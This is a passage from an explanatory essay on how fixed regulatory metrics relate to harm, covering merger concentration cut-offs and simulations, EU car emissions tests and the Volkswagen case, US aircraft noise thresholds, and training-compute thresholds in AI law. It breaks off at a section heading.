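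The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2025), in a case about glue, explains that the agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines set a rebuttable presumption that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example meets the 1,800 condition but not the 30% condition. If a firm with 29% of the market buys one with 2%, and 23 tiny firms share the rest, the merger meets only the 30% condition, because the HHI is then below 1,200.

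The companies can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market or that the merger would cut costs in a way that benefits customers. But before they sign anything, they can use the numbers to estimate whether the presumption will apply. In a market with an HHI above 1,800, a firm with a 15% share can buy a competitor with a share of up to 3.3% without triggering it. If the firm wants to buy a larger competitor, it can work out how much of the combined business it would have to sell to avoid the presumption.

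These calculations depend on what counts as the market. Suppose the five firms all sell paint in shops, and builders' merchants sell just as much paint from hundreds of tiny producers. If the market includes both shops and merchants, each of the five firms has half the share it had before. The HHI is then about 560 and the merger adds 75 points, so there is no presumption.

A common way to define the market is the hypothetical monopolist test. Under this test, a group of products counts as a market if a single firm that controlled all of them would profit from a small but lasting price increase. If too many customers would buy something else, the group is too narrow. Applying the test requires forecasting how customers would behave, so the simple metric may depend on a small simulation.

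### The Henkel case

The FTC's complaint concerned an April 2025 agreement by Henkel, the maker of Loctite glue, to buy its competitor Liquid Nails for $725 million. According to Mondaq's *Henkel/Liquid Nails*, the FTC defined the market as construction adhesive cartridges sold through US retailers. The companies argued that this definition was too narrow because it left out sales to professionals through other channels, and too broad because it grouped products that didn't compete closely.

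The court accepted the FTC's definition, under which the combined firm would have had 84% of sales by value and 92% by volume. The 84% share alone implies an HHI above 7,000. The court relied on the FTC's economic analysis, evidence from a 2022 supply shortage, and the fact that the companies had long treated retail as a separate channel. It also gave a lot of weight to internal documents that identified each brand as the other's main competitor. It permanently blocked the deal in August 2026.

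Mondaq's *Nail In The Coffin For Construction Adhesive Deal* reports that the companies included a break-up fee in their agreement and allowed almost eighteen months for approval. Their market shares were so high that they could foresee the risk of losing and plan for it, but they still waited sixteen months for a decision. The presumption is much less informative when a plausible change in the market's boundaries would move a deal below the cut-off.

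### A stable metric with a moving cut-off

The HHI has been in the agencies' guidelines since 1982, but the cut-offs have changed. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the 2010 Guidelines presumed harm only if the HHI ended above 2,500 and had risen by more than 200. The 2023 version went back to the older figures of 1,800 and 100. The merger that takes the HHI from 2,250 to 2,550 triggers the presumption under both versions. But if six firms have shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%, a merger of the two smallest raises the HHI from 1,850 to 2,050 and triggers the presumption only under the 2023 version.

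After the change of administration in 2025, the FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told his staff that the 2023 Guidelines remained in effect. He argued that no business could plan around guidelines that were "one election away from rescission". The Justice Department said it would also keep using them until further notice. They still appear to be in force in autumn 2026, when Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) cites them as current guidance on mergers with failing firms.

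But the Guidelines don't bind judges. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts had cited them mainly for basic propositions that earlier versions also contained. One reason was that the agencies hadn't yet brought cases on the more aggressive new theories. A company that expects to go to trial therefore has to study past judgments as well as the published cut-offs. The agencies haven't applied the cut-offs mechanically either. In the early 2000s they let some mergers through despite high HHI figures, according to their own data.

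### How a merger simulation works

Merging the two smallest firms in the first example adds 300 points to the HHI whether they are each other's closest competitors or sell to quite different customers. A merger simulation is meant to distinguish these cases by predicting prices.

Suppose the five firms sell 400 tins of paint a week at £10 each. Dale, with 15% of the market, sells 60, and Elm, with 10%, sells 40. An economist first uses past prices and sales to estimate demand. She estimates that if Dale charged £1 more, it would lose 15 sales a week, and 6 of those customers would switch to Elm. If Elm charged £1 more, it would lose 10 sales a week, and 6 of those customers would switch to Dale.

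The economist then assumes a form of competition, commonly that each firm chooses its most profitable price given what the others charge. The economist can use this assumption to infer a firm's costs. If Dale charged £1 more, it would earn an extra £60 on its existing sales but lose the profit on 15 tins. If £10 is already the best price, the gain and loss must be equal, so Dale makes £4 profit on each tin and spends £6 to supply it. The same reasoning gives the same cost for Elm.

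Finally, the computer calculates the most profitable prices after the merger. Dale's new owner also owns Elm, so it still earns a profit from the 6 customers who switch between them, which makes higher prices worthwhile. If the other firms keep charging £10, the most profitable prices are £11.68 for Dale and £12.21 for Elm, increases of 17% and 22%. A full simulation would also let the other firms respond. If the two brands were distant competitors and only 1.5 customers a week switched between them in each direction, their prices would rise by only 2% and 3%, even though the HHI would be the same.

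A simpler calculation, which economists call upward pricing pressure, leaves out the new prices. It multiplies the proportion of Dale's lost customers who go to Elm by Elm's profit per tin, which gives 6/15 × £4, or £1.60. This measures how much the merger encourages Dale to raise its price, but not how far the price would rise. *Judicial Response to the 2010 Horizontal Merger Guidelines* notes that the 2010 Guidelines embraced the approach while keeping the presumption based on concentration. In the draft they published for comment, the Justice Department and FTC (2010) had warned that merger analysis was not the "uniform application of a single methodology". One former senior official read the new Guidelines as abandoning the old concentration screens, although the text still contained them.

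Full simulations require an assumption about the shape of demand, which can greatly change the predicted price rise. Suppose two equally large firms plan to merge. Each earns £4 on a £10 tin, and a fifth of the customers who leave either firm would go to the other. If demand is a straight line, so that every extra £1 loses the same number of sales, the merger raises their prices by 5%. If every 1% price increase loses roughly the same percentage of sales, it raises them by 20%. Both curves match the firms' current sales and their customers' response to a small price change. Past data may not show which is right, because the firms may never have charged such high prices.

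A company planning a merger can't know which curve the agency's economists will choose, and it seldom has its competitors' detailed sales data. The agencies could improve predictability by naming a model and dictating its inputs, as the EPA does for air pollution. They would first need evidence that one model predicts prices well across very different industries.

### How the forecasts compare with real mergers

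In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (2006), Craig Peters simulated five US airline mergers from the 1980s using data from before each merger, then compared the predicted fares with what passengers later paid. A standard model predicted that fares would rise by about 20% after Northwest merged with Republic, but they rose by about 7%. Fares rose by about 29% after Continental merged with People Express, when the model had predicted about 6%. Peters concluded that much of the error came from the supply side, either because costs changed or because the airlines didn't compete as the model assumed.

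Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven got more encouraging results in *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016). They studied a merger that brought two leading Swedish brands of paracetamol, Alvedon and Panodil, under one owner. The merged firm raised its prices by about 40%. The simulations predicted large increases, which were about right or moderately too low. However, they wrongly predicted a larger percentage increase for the smaller brand, and they underestimated how much some competitors would raise their prices.

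A court deciding whether to block the Swedish merger could have used that forecast despite its mistakes, because the court only needed to know that a large price increase was likely. The airline forecasts are more worrying, because a regulator using them to rank the mergers by predicted harm would have put Northwest's well above Continental's, although prices actually rose more after Continental's. Six mergers in two industries are too few to establish how often forecasts get the ranking wrong.

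The HHI doesn't predict prices, so these tests don't show that it is more accurate. A fair comparison would measure how well each method identifies harmful mergers. In *The Structural Presumption and the Safe Harbor in Merger Review* (2017), the economist John Kwoka compared concentration figures with the results of completed mergers. He found that mergers in highly concentrated markets usually led to higher prices, which supports presuming that such mergers are harmful. But researchers tend to study mergers that already look suspicious, and they can't observe what would have happened if blocked mergers had gone ahead.

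The theory supports the test's use of the increase in the HHI more than its use of the level. In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (2022), Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston examined how large a cost saving a merger needs to leave customers no worse off. In the standard models they examined, the required saving depends on the increase in the HHI and not on its level. The level may still matter for another kind of harm, because a few large firms can coordinate their prices more easily than many small ones.

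None of this evidence is precise enough to show that the HHI cut-off should be 1,800 rather than 2,500. The agencies said that experience since 2010 justified the lower figure, but they didn't publish the evidence behind that judgment. The newer 30% test has a similar weakness, because the 1963 Supreme Court case that the agencies cite for it concerned a merger that raised the HHI by roughly 600, while the Guidelines require an increase of only 100. The argument for the exact cut-offs therefore depends much more on giving companies a known number than on the accuracy of that number.

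### A model in court: *United States v AT&T*

The HHI doesn't help with every kind of merger. When the telecoms company AT&T agreed to buy the media company Time Warner in 2016, the main concern was that AT&T sold television subscriptions, through DirecTV and other services, while Time Warner owned channels that competing distributors needed. Because the companies operated at different stages of the supply chain, the merger added little to concentration in either market. The Justice Department sued to block the deal and relied partly on a bargaining model by the economist Carl Shapiro.

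An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that if a distributor lost Time Warner's channels, 10% of its subscribers would leave and 30% of those would join DirecTV, which earns $40 a month from each. A blackout would then bring DirecTV $1.20 a month for every subscriber the distributor had before. After the merger, Time Warner would share in that gain, so it could negotiate more aggressively. If the two sides split the difference equally, the distributor pays 60 cents more per subscriber each month. If only 5% of subscribers would leave, the increase halves to 30 cents.

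Judge Richard Leon rejected the government's case in 2018. He found that the evidence did not support important inputs to Shapiro's model, including how many subscribers would leave, how many of those would switch to AT&T and how much AT&T earned from them. The model also did not account for Time Warner's offer to let distributors take price disputes to arbitration, during which they could keep the channels. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. Neither court held that judges should ignore simulations, and the appeals court accepted the general idea that a merger can increase bargaining power.

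The judge had good reason to examine the model's inputs closely because its results were sensitive to them, especially since the predicted effect on the average bill was less than a dollar a month. But his decision came about twenty months after the companies announced the deal. The companies could not have used the model to predict his decision, since the government's economist built it for the case and the judge rejected it only after hearing from both sides' experts.

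### Instructions for each person

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that technology will remove the conflict between accuracy and predictability. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predict that lawmakers will state a general goal and software will work out what it requires in each situation. The software would then give each person a simple instruction, which they call a microdirective. For example, a driver might see a speed limit on the dashboard, adjusted for the weather, the traffic and the driver's experience. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and as well suited to the facts as a standard, so lawmakers would no longer face the trade-off that Kaplow described.

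This seems most plausible for driving. Millions of people make similar trips every day, and researchers could soon see whether the instructions reduced accidents. Mergers are much rarer, and their effects take years to appear. Cheap computing would have helped Peters run more simulations, but he still wouldn't have known how the airlines would compete after they merged. Software trained on past court decisions could avoid this problem by predicting what a judge would decide, but it would reproduce the judges' mistakes.

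People also need a way to challenge an instruction. Suppose the dashboard shows a limit of 41 miles an hour and the police fine the driver for doing 45. If the state keeps the sensor readings and the exact version of the program it used, the driver could ask an expert to rerun it. That would show whether the software produced 41 from those readings, but not whether 41 was a reasonable limit. To dispute the limit, the driver would need evidence about the model, which few people could afford to gather over a speeding fine.

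Frequent updates cause a different problem. They do little harm to a driver, who needs an instruction only for the next few seconds, but a developer who learns in 2026 that a building can be 12 metres tall may not finish it until 2029. If an updated program reduces the limit to 10 metres in the meantime, the original answer was useless for planning. The government can solve this by promising to honour the original answer, but it then has to accept any errors that the update would have corrected.

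People also can't learn from a bare instruction what they could do differently. A firm with a 15% share can see from the HHI formula why buying a competitor with 10% triggers the presumption and how much it would have to sell to avoid it. If a program only outputs "blocked", the firm has to try one variation after another. Judges give reasons partly so that people can apply them to the next case. From Leon's judgment, for example, future litigants could learn which inputs they would need to support.

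The US tax authority already offers something like an individual instruction, without software. A taxpayer can describe a planned transaction, pay a fee and ask for a private letter ruling on how the law applies. If the description was accurate and complete, the authority will normally honour the ruling, even if it later changes its general view. Other taxpayers can't rely on that ruling, so anyone who wants the same certainty has to apply separately.

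## How a fixed measure loses its link to the harm

A fixed metric may be well calibrated when the legislature adopts it and badly calibrated twenty years later, even though the law hasn't changed. A tax authority that honours an old private ruling has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it also preserves any mistake in the ruling.

One cause is gaming, in which parties improve the reading without reducing the harm. If a regulator judges a factory by a single air monitor on its north fence, the owner can move the chimney to the south side. The other cause is drift, in which the world or people's knowledge of it changes while the metric stays the same. Families may move in next to the factory, or doctors may discover that the dust is twice as dangerous as they thought. The same reading then corresponds to more harm, even if the factory changes nothing. Banks game capital rules when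 they choose model inputs to lower their requirements. A cut-off for AI training compute is subject to drift because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described gaming in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Bank of England, where he worked, had relied on a stable relationship between interest rates and money supply growth, but the relationship then broke down.

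Goodhart's law is a serious threat when changing the reading is easier than reducing the harm. The later and simpler version that people usually quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong. Breath alcohol has been a legal target for decades, and it still predicts crashes well. Drivers have no easy way to lower the reading except to drink less or wait, and both make them safer. Goodhart's law concerns only the effects of pressure, so it doesn't cover drift.

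Rewarding good scores on a metric can weaken its link to the harm even if nobody cheats. Suppose a fuel test is off by up to 10% in either direction for each car model, and a government gives a tax break to models that score below 100 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre. A model that emits 105 grams but scores 98 gets the tax break, while one that emits 95 but scores 103 does not. Buyers then shift towards models whose emissions the test understates, and average emissions fall by less than average scores do.

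### The old European car test

Since 2009, EU law has set each car manufacturer a target for the average CO2 emissions of the new cars it sells. A manufacturer that misses its target now pays €95 per car for each gram per kilometre above it, so one that sells a million cars and misses by one gram per kilometre pays €95 million.

Until 2017 the readings came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a prescribed pattern of speeds while equipment collected the exhaust. The test took 20 minutes, according to Auto Express, and covered 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h, with gentle acceleration and the air conditioning off. Because every car followed the same pattern, regulators and buyers could compare one car with another.

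The rules let manufacturers lower the result without reducing the fuel a car used on the road. They could run the test at the warm end of the permitted range of 20 to 30°C and start with a fully charged battery, so that the engine burned no fuel to charge it. They could then declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between official and actual emissions for over a decade. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses records from a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage, together with newer data from meters inside cars. The figures below leave out plug-in hybrids.

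| Year of first registration | Gap under the NEDC | Gap under its replacement, the WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| **2001** | 4% | – |
| **2016** | about 37% | – |
| **2018** | 30% | about 8% |
| **2023** | – | 12% (drivers' logs), 19% (meters) |

ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) combined 15 sources from eight countries and found a rise from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The levels differ because the sources cover different drivers, but both series rise steeply.

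Legislators could have corrected a constant gap between official and road emissions with a simple conversion, as with the dust monitor that always caught 80% of the dust. A growing gap makes progress look faster than it is. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*, official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap, which was 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017, gives road emissions of about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of 10%.

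The timing suggests that the targets contributed. Official values fell by about 1% a year until 2007 and 3% a year from 2008, around the time the EU adopted its first binding targets. When the gap stopped growing in 2017, the ICCT suggested that manufacturers faced little pressure because the next targets were three years away, and that public scrutiny may have deterred "further test optimization". It also pointed to falling sales of diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps.

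This doesn't show how much of the gap was deliberate. Engines that switch off when the car stops, for example, save more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway. Engineers might have adopted them without trying to exploit the test, and the gap would still have grown.

### Volkswagen

The Volkswagen case of 2015 was a fraud involving nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University working for the ICCT published measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads with portable equipment on board. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the US limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

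In September 2015, the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected a laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

American and European law both banned such software, but a manufacturer could legally charge a battery before the NEDC test. Both practices relied on knowing exactly what the test would involve. A fixed procedure lets every laboratory get the same result, but it also lets an engineer or a computer program prepare for the test.

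### A better laboratory test

The EU's first fix was a more realistic test cycle, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It is still a laboratory test, but it lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, reaches 131 km/h and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. The EU introduced it for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later.

The WLTP clearly narrowed the gap. For cars from 2018, the gap was 30% with the old test and about 8% with the new one. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) reports similar figures of 32.7% and 7.7%. These comparisons use a single year, so changes in how people drove can't explain the difference.

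However, the EU had set its targets for the old test. A car scores about 21% higher on the WLTP on average, so a target of 95 grams would become about 115. Applying that average to every manufacturer would have been too generous to some and too strict for others, so the EU based each manufacturer's new target on the ratio between its own two sets of results. This gave manufacturers another way to game the rules, because reporting high WLTP values during the changeover would get them a looser target afterwards. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found signs of this and required manufacturers to report the values they had measured instead of the ones they declared.

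Since 2021, new cars with engines have also had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from nearly 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Drivers' logs give a lower figure, probably because they mostly cover private cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps.

In 2017 the ICCT warned in *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* that the new test "contains new loopholes". So far the gap has grown much more slowly than that warning might suggest. The drivers' logs show no further increase in 2024. Dutch fuel-card data analysed by the research institute TNO (2025) show that the gap shrank from 2018 to 2022 and then began to grow again.

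A larger problem is that the gap varies between makes, from about 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat. If a Toyota and a Renault both have an official value of 120 grams, the Toyota emits about 131 grams on the road and the Renault about 151, so no single correction would make the official values fair to both. This difference doesn't prove gaming, since Toyota sells many hybrids, which may suit the test differently.

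### Testing on the road

The EU added a test of real driving emissions (RDE) for NOx and particles in 2017. A technician attaches portable equipment to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on a motorway. The test would be hard to detect with software like Volkswagen's because it looks like ordinary driving.

Road tests are more realistic than laboratory tests, but their results are less repeatable. Wind and traffic vary from one drive to the next, and portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones. The rules reduce some of this variation by restricting the temperature, the altitude and how aggressively the technician may drive. To allow for the rest, EU law sets the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a margin called a conformity factor.

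The laboratory limit for NOx from a diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometre. The first conformity factor allowed 2.1 times that on the road, or 168 milligrams, and the second allowed 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams. Part of the original allowance gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. The rest, equal to 50% of the laboratory limit, covered measurement uncertainty. As the measuring equipment improved, regulators cut this margin to 43% and then 10%, lowering the road limit to 88 milligrams.

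A generous margin prevents a clean car from failing because of a bad instrument, but it also lets a dirtier car pass. Under the 1.5 factor, a car that actually emitted 110 milligrams would usually have passed, even though that is well above the laboratory limit. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the 2.1 factor in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to loosen the legal limit in this way. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the factor was lawful.

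The EU has no equivalent road limit for CO2. It plans instead to keep the laboratory test and use the meters to correct it. Under the ICCT's proposal, if a manufacturer's gap grew from 15% to 20%, a target of 100 grams would fall to about 96 (100 × 1.15 ÷ 1.20 = 95.8), so the manufacturer would gain nothing from widening the gap. EU law requires the Commission to assess such a mechanism by 2026, for use from 2030. US regulators already update the factors they use to estimate real emissions when they write fuel-economy rules (ICCT, 2017).

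### Plug-in hybrids

The official values are much less realistic for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains. Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new cars in Europe in 2025, according to New Mobility News (2026).

A laboratory can measure what a plug-in hybrid emits with a full battery and with an empty one, but not how often its owner will charge it. The WLTP therefore assumes a share of driving with the battery in use, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. With a utility factor of 80%, its official value is 20% of 150, or 30 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on the battery, the car emits an average of 105 grams per kilometre, 3.5 times the official value.

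Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 265% more than their official values, and those from 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times as much. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that emissions were six times the official values for 2024. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports the group's averages as 145 grams on the road and 24 grams officially. The underlying data come from the European Environment Agency. Recent samples are small and may over-represent expensive cars.

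Much of this gap was there from the beginning because regulators overestimated how often people would charge their cars, which was a calibration error rather than gaming. The gap's later growth looks more like Goodhart's law. Transport & Environment found that the average electric range rose by 25% between 2021 and 2023, which raised the utility factors and lowered the official values, but emissions on the road rose by 5%. Manufacturers had found that they could cheaply lower the official values by selling cars with bigger batteries to people who didn't charge them much. They didn't have to deceive anyone, and some may have expected drivers to charge more.

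In 2022 the EU agreed to correct the utility factors in two steps (CleanTechnica, *EU to End Undercounting of Plug-in Hybrid Emissions*, 2022). The first took effect in 2025. The second was due on 29 November 2026, but the day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. According to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (2026), the Commission wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculations. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that the Commission acknowledges in its draft a "significant difference" between official and actual emissions. The European Parliament and the member states can still object.

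These cars also distort the overall results. Díaz and colleagues estimate that, among new cars that weren't fully electric, official emissions fell by 16% from 2018 to 2023 while emissions on the road fell by only 1%. The 1% is probably too low, because they used drivers' logs for the earlier year and meters for the later one, and meters show a gap between official and road emissions that is 5 to 7 percentage points larger. But even a fall of 6% would be less than half the official one.

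### Aircraft noise: the 65-decibel line

Airport noise in the United States shows how a metric can lose its link to the harm without anyone gaming it. The Aviation Safety and Noise Abatement Act of 1979 required the government to establish a single system for measuring noise around airports. The system had to apply uniformly and have a "highly reliable relationship" with how people said they reacted to noise.

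The FAA chose the day-night average sound level (DNL). As Casper's *How does the FAA assess overall aircraft noise exposure?* (2026) explains, DNL adds up all the aircraft noise in 24 hours and counts each flight between 10 pm and 7 am as ten. The FAA usually averages the result over a year. Airports seldom rely on microphones and instead use an FAA computer model to draw map contours joining places with the same DNL, so the metric is itself the output of a simulation with a prescribed method.

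Decibels are logarithmic, so an increase of 10 means ten times as much sound energy. Suppose each aircraft that passes over a house delivers as much energy as a 90-decibel noise lasting one second. A DNL of 65 decibels can then come from about 270 such flights during the day, 27 at night, or 27 during the day that are each 10 decibels louder, and all three patterns count as equally bad under the metric.

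The cut-off is 65 decibels. AVweb's *FAA Seeks Members For Overdue Noise Panel* (2026) traces it to a 1976 federal policy, which the FAA built into its land-use guidelines in 1981. The cut-off helps determine whether land is suitable for housing, which homes can get federal money for soundproofing, and whether a project's noise counts as significant in an environmental review. The figure was a compromise from the start. In 1974 the EPA had named 55 decibels as the level that would protect people's health and welfare, without considering cost.

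### What residents said

The evidence linking DNL to annoyance came from a curve that the researcher Theodore Schultz published in 1978 and a federal committee updated in 1992. The curve combined surveys about aircraft, road traffic and trains. On the updated curve, about 12% of people exposed to 65 decibels were highly annoyed.

The FAA then commissioned the Neighborhood Environmental Survey, which it published in 2021. Researchers posted questionnaires to people living around 20 airports and received more than 10,000 replies. They asked how much various features of the neighbourhood had bothered people over the past year, and listed aircraft noise among them so that respondents wouldn't guess the survey's purpose. Anyone who chose "very" or "extremely" for aircraft noise counted as highly annoyed. The researchers compared the answers with the modelled DNL at each address. The last column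 below uses the imaginary flights from the earlier example.

| DNL | Highly annoyed, 1992 curve | Highly annoyed, new survey | Daytime flights in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **65 dB** | 12.3% | 60–71% | 270 |
| **60 dB** | 6.5% | 44–54% | 86 |
| **55 dB** | 3.3% | 28–37% | 27 |
| **50 dB** | 1.7% | 15–23% | 9 |

If a government still wanted only 12% of people at the cut-off to be highly annoyed, it would have to set the cut-off below 50 decibels. In the example, that would mean reducing flights over the house from 270 to fewer than nine.

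About 60% of those who received the questionnaire didn't reply, and annoyed people may have been more likely to reply. Hiding the survey's purpose reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Still, only an extraordinary bias could raise the share of annoyed people from 12% to 60%, so the old curve almost certainly understates annoyance today.

The reason is less clear. People may have become less tolerant of noise. Modern aircraft are quieter but more frequent, and ten quiet flights may be worse than one loud flight with the same DNL. The old curve may also have been wrong for aircraft from the start, because people tend to find aircraft more annoying than road traffic at the same noise level. In that last case only our knowledge has changed, and none of the three explanations requires an airport to have manipulated its readings.

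A metric can also discourage useful measures that don't affect the reading. In July 2026 the FAA approved a noise programme for the airport in Madison, Wisconsin, which made the airport eligible for federal soundproofing money. But the FAA refused to include a measure encouraging the Air National Guard to limit its hours of operation. Dane County Regional Airport (2026) explains that there were too few night flights for the measure to shrink the noise contours. The Guard will continue to avoid night flights where it can, but it gets no credit for this under the programme.

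### Why the old number survives

The FAA opened a review of its noise policy in 2023 and received 4,857 comments. In 2024 Congress ordered the agency to set up an advisory committee to assess the metric and the cut-off. The committee's recommendations were due in January 2026, but the FAA did not invite applications for membership until July. The FAA's *Noise Policy Review*, last updated in September 2026, states that the agency will make no decision until the committee has reported. The cut-off is still 65 decibels, more than five years after the survey.

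One obstacle to changing the number is that people have already invested based on it. Cities have allowed housing just outside the 65-decibel contour, and airports have planned runways around it. The FAA told Congress that the survey results "do not invalidate prior or ongoing project actions". Car manufacturers also design models years ahead, and Potter expects them to plan their 2027 and 2028 plug-in hybrids around the current utility factors. These investments are a good reason to give people notice and exempt projects already under way, but a weaker reason to keep using the number for projects that nobody has started. Manufacturers had known since 2022 that the second correction was coming, so the Commission's delay mostly benefits those who didn't prepare for it.

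A new metric also makes old records harder to use. To compare cars from 2009 and 2022, Dornoff and colleagues had to divide the WLTP values by 1.21, although the right factor differs from car to car. An airport that stopped using DNL would struggle to show whether its neighbourhood was noisier than in the 1990s. Measuring both ways for a few years solves much of this problem, because researchers can then study how the two sets of readings relate.

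Finally, some parties benefit from the old number. Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay to the utility factors. The American Association of Airport Executives, whose members could face new costs under a lower noise cut-off, argued in its comments that the FAA hadn't produced enough research to justify a change and should analyse the financial impact first. The request for a financial analysis is reasonable, because many more homes could qualify for soundproofing. But waiting for more research harms residents, each of whom has much less reason to lobby than an airport does.

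Using one number for several purposes makes all these obstacles worse. Lowering the FAA's cut-off to 60 decibels could change which homes qualify for money, where cities discourage housing and which projects need a fuller environmental study. The FAA could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each purpose and revising them at different times.

### A new cut-off or a new metric

Changing the cut-off is the easier kind of revision, because airports could find the 60-decibel contour with the software and flight records they already have. Changing it works if DNL still ranks places correctly, so that a neighbourhood at 65 decibels is worse off than one at 60, and only the amount of annoyance at each level has changed.

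As with THC, moving the cut-off doesn't help if the same reading can mean very different amounts of harm. If residents under 270 quiet flights are far more annoyed than those under 27 loud ones, any DNL cut-off will treat one group wrongly. The FAA would then need another metric, perhaps a count of flights above a certain loudness, to replace or supplement DNL. The survey's average curve can't show whether annoyance differs in this way, so researchers would have to compare neighbourhoods with the same DNL but different patterns of flights.

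Gaming usually calls for a change of metric too. A stricter CO2 target on the NEDC would have made exploiting the test even more profitable, and manufacturers with the largest gaps would have met the target most easily. Revising the utility factors is a small change of this kind, because it alters only one assumption in the test procedure.

American law prohibits civil aircraft from flying faster than sound (Mach 1) over land because they create a sonic boom, but in the right conditions an aircraft can fly slightly faster than sound without the boom reaching the ground. Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) describes a proposal, which the FAA is considering, to replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at the surface. Surface pressure is much closer to the harm than speed is, but it is harder to check. A pilot can read the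 aircraft's speed in the cockpit, while an operator would have to convince the FAA beforehand, through "measurement, modeling, or other methods", that the pressure on the ground would stay below the limit.

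## Training compute as the fixed measure in AI law

The developer of an AI model can find its training compute in company records, as a pilot can read an aircraft's speed in the cockpit. The model's capabilities are more closely related to the harm it could cause, but they are harder to determine. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to help decide which developers have extra safety duties.

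Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, the laws write them as powers of ten. The EU's main cut-off is 10^25 FLOP, or 1 followed by 25 zeros.

### Estimating the total

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, known as parameters. During training it processes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and tries to predict each one from those before it. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore

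training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 billion) × (15 trillion), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU cut-off. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 30 billion for each token, an estimate based on the full trillion is about 33 times too high.

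A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would finish the 15-trillion-token run in about 26 days. If they actually ran at 50%, the same 26 days would come to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would be over the threshold.

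The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to estimate training compute with any method it judges accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. This margin is wide for a legal threshold, but it does little harm if the aim is to find the most powerful models, because the largest training runs use more than ten times the EU cut-off.

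The choice of which compute to count can change the total by much more than 30%. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission interprets this as follows.

| Activity | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| **The main training run and the developer's later training of the same model** | Yes |
| **Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer then discards** | Yes |
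| **Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one** | Yes |
| **Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible** | No |
| **Training a larger model for this one to imitate** | No |
| **Training reward models, which score a model's answers during training** | No |
| **Testing the model, or experiments that only teach the researchers something** | No |

### The European presumption

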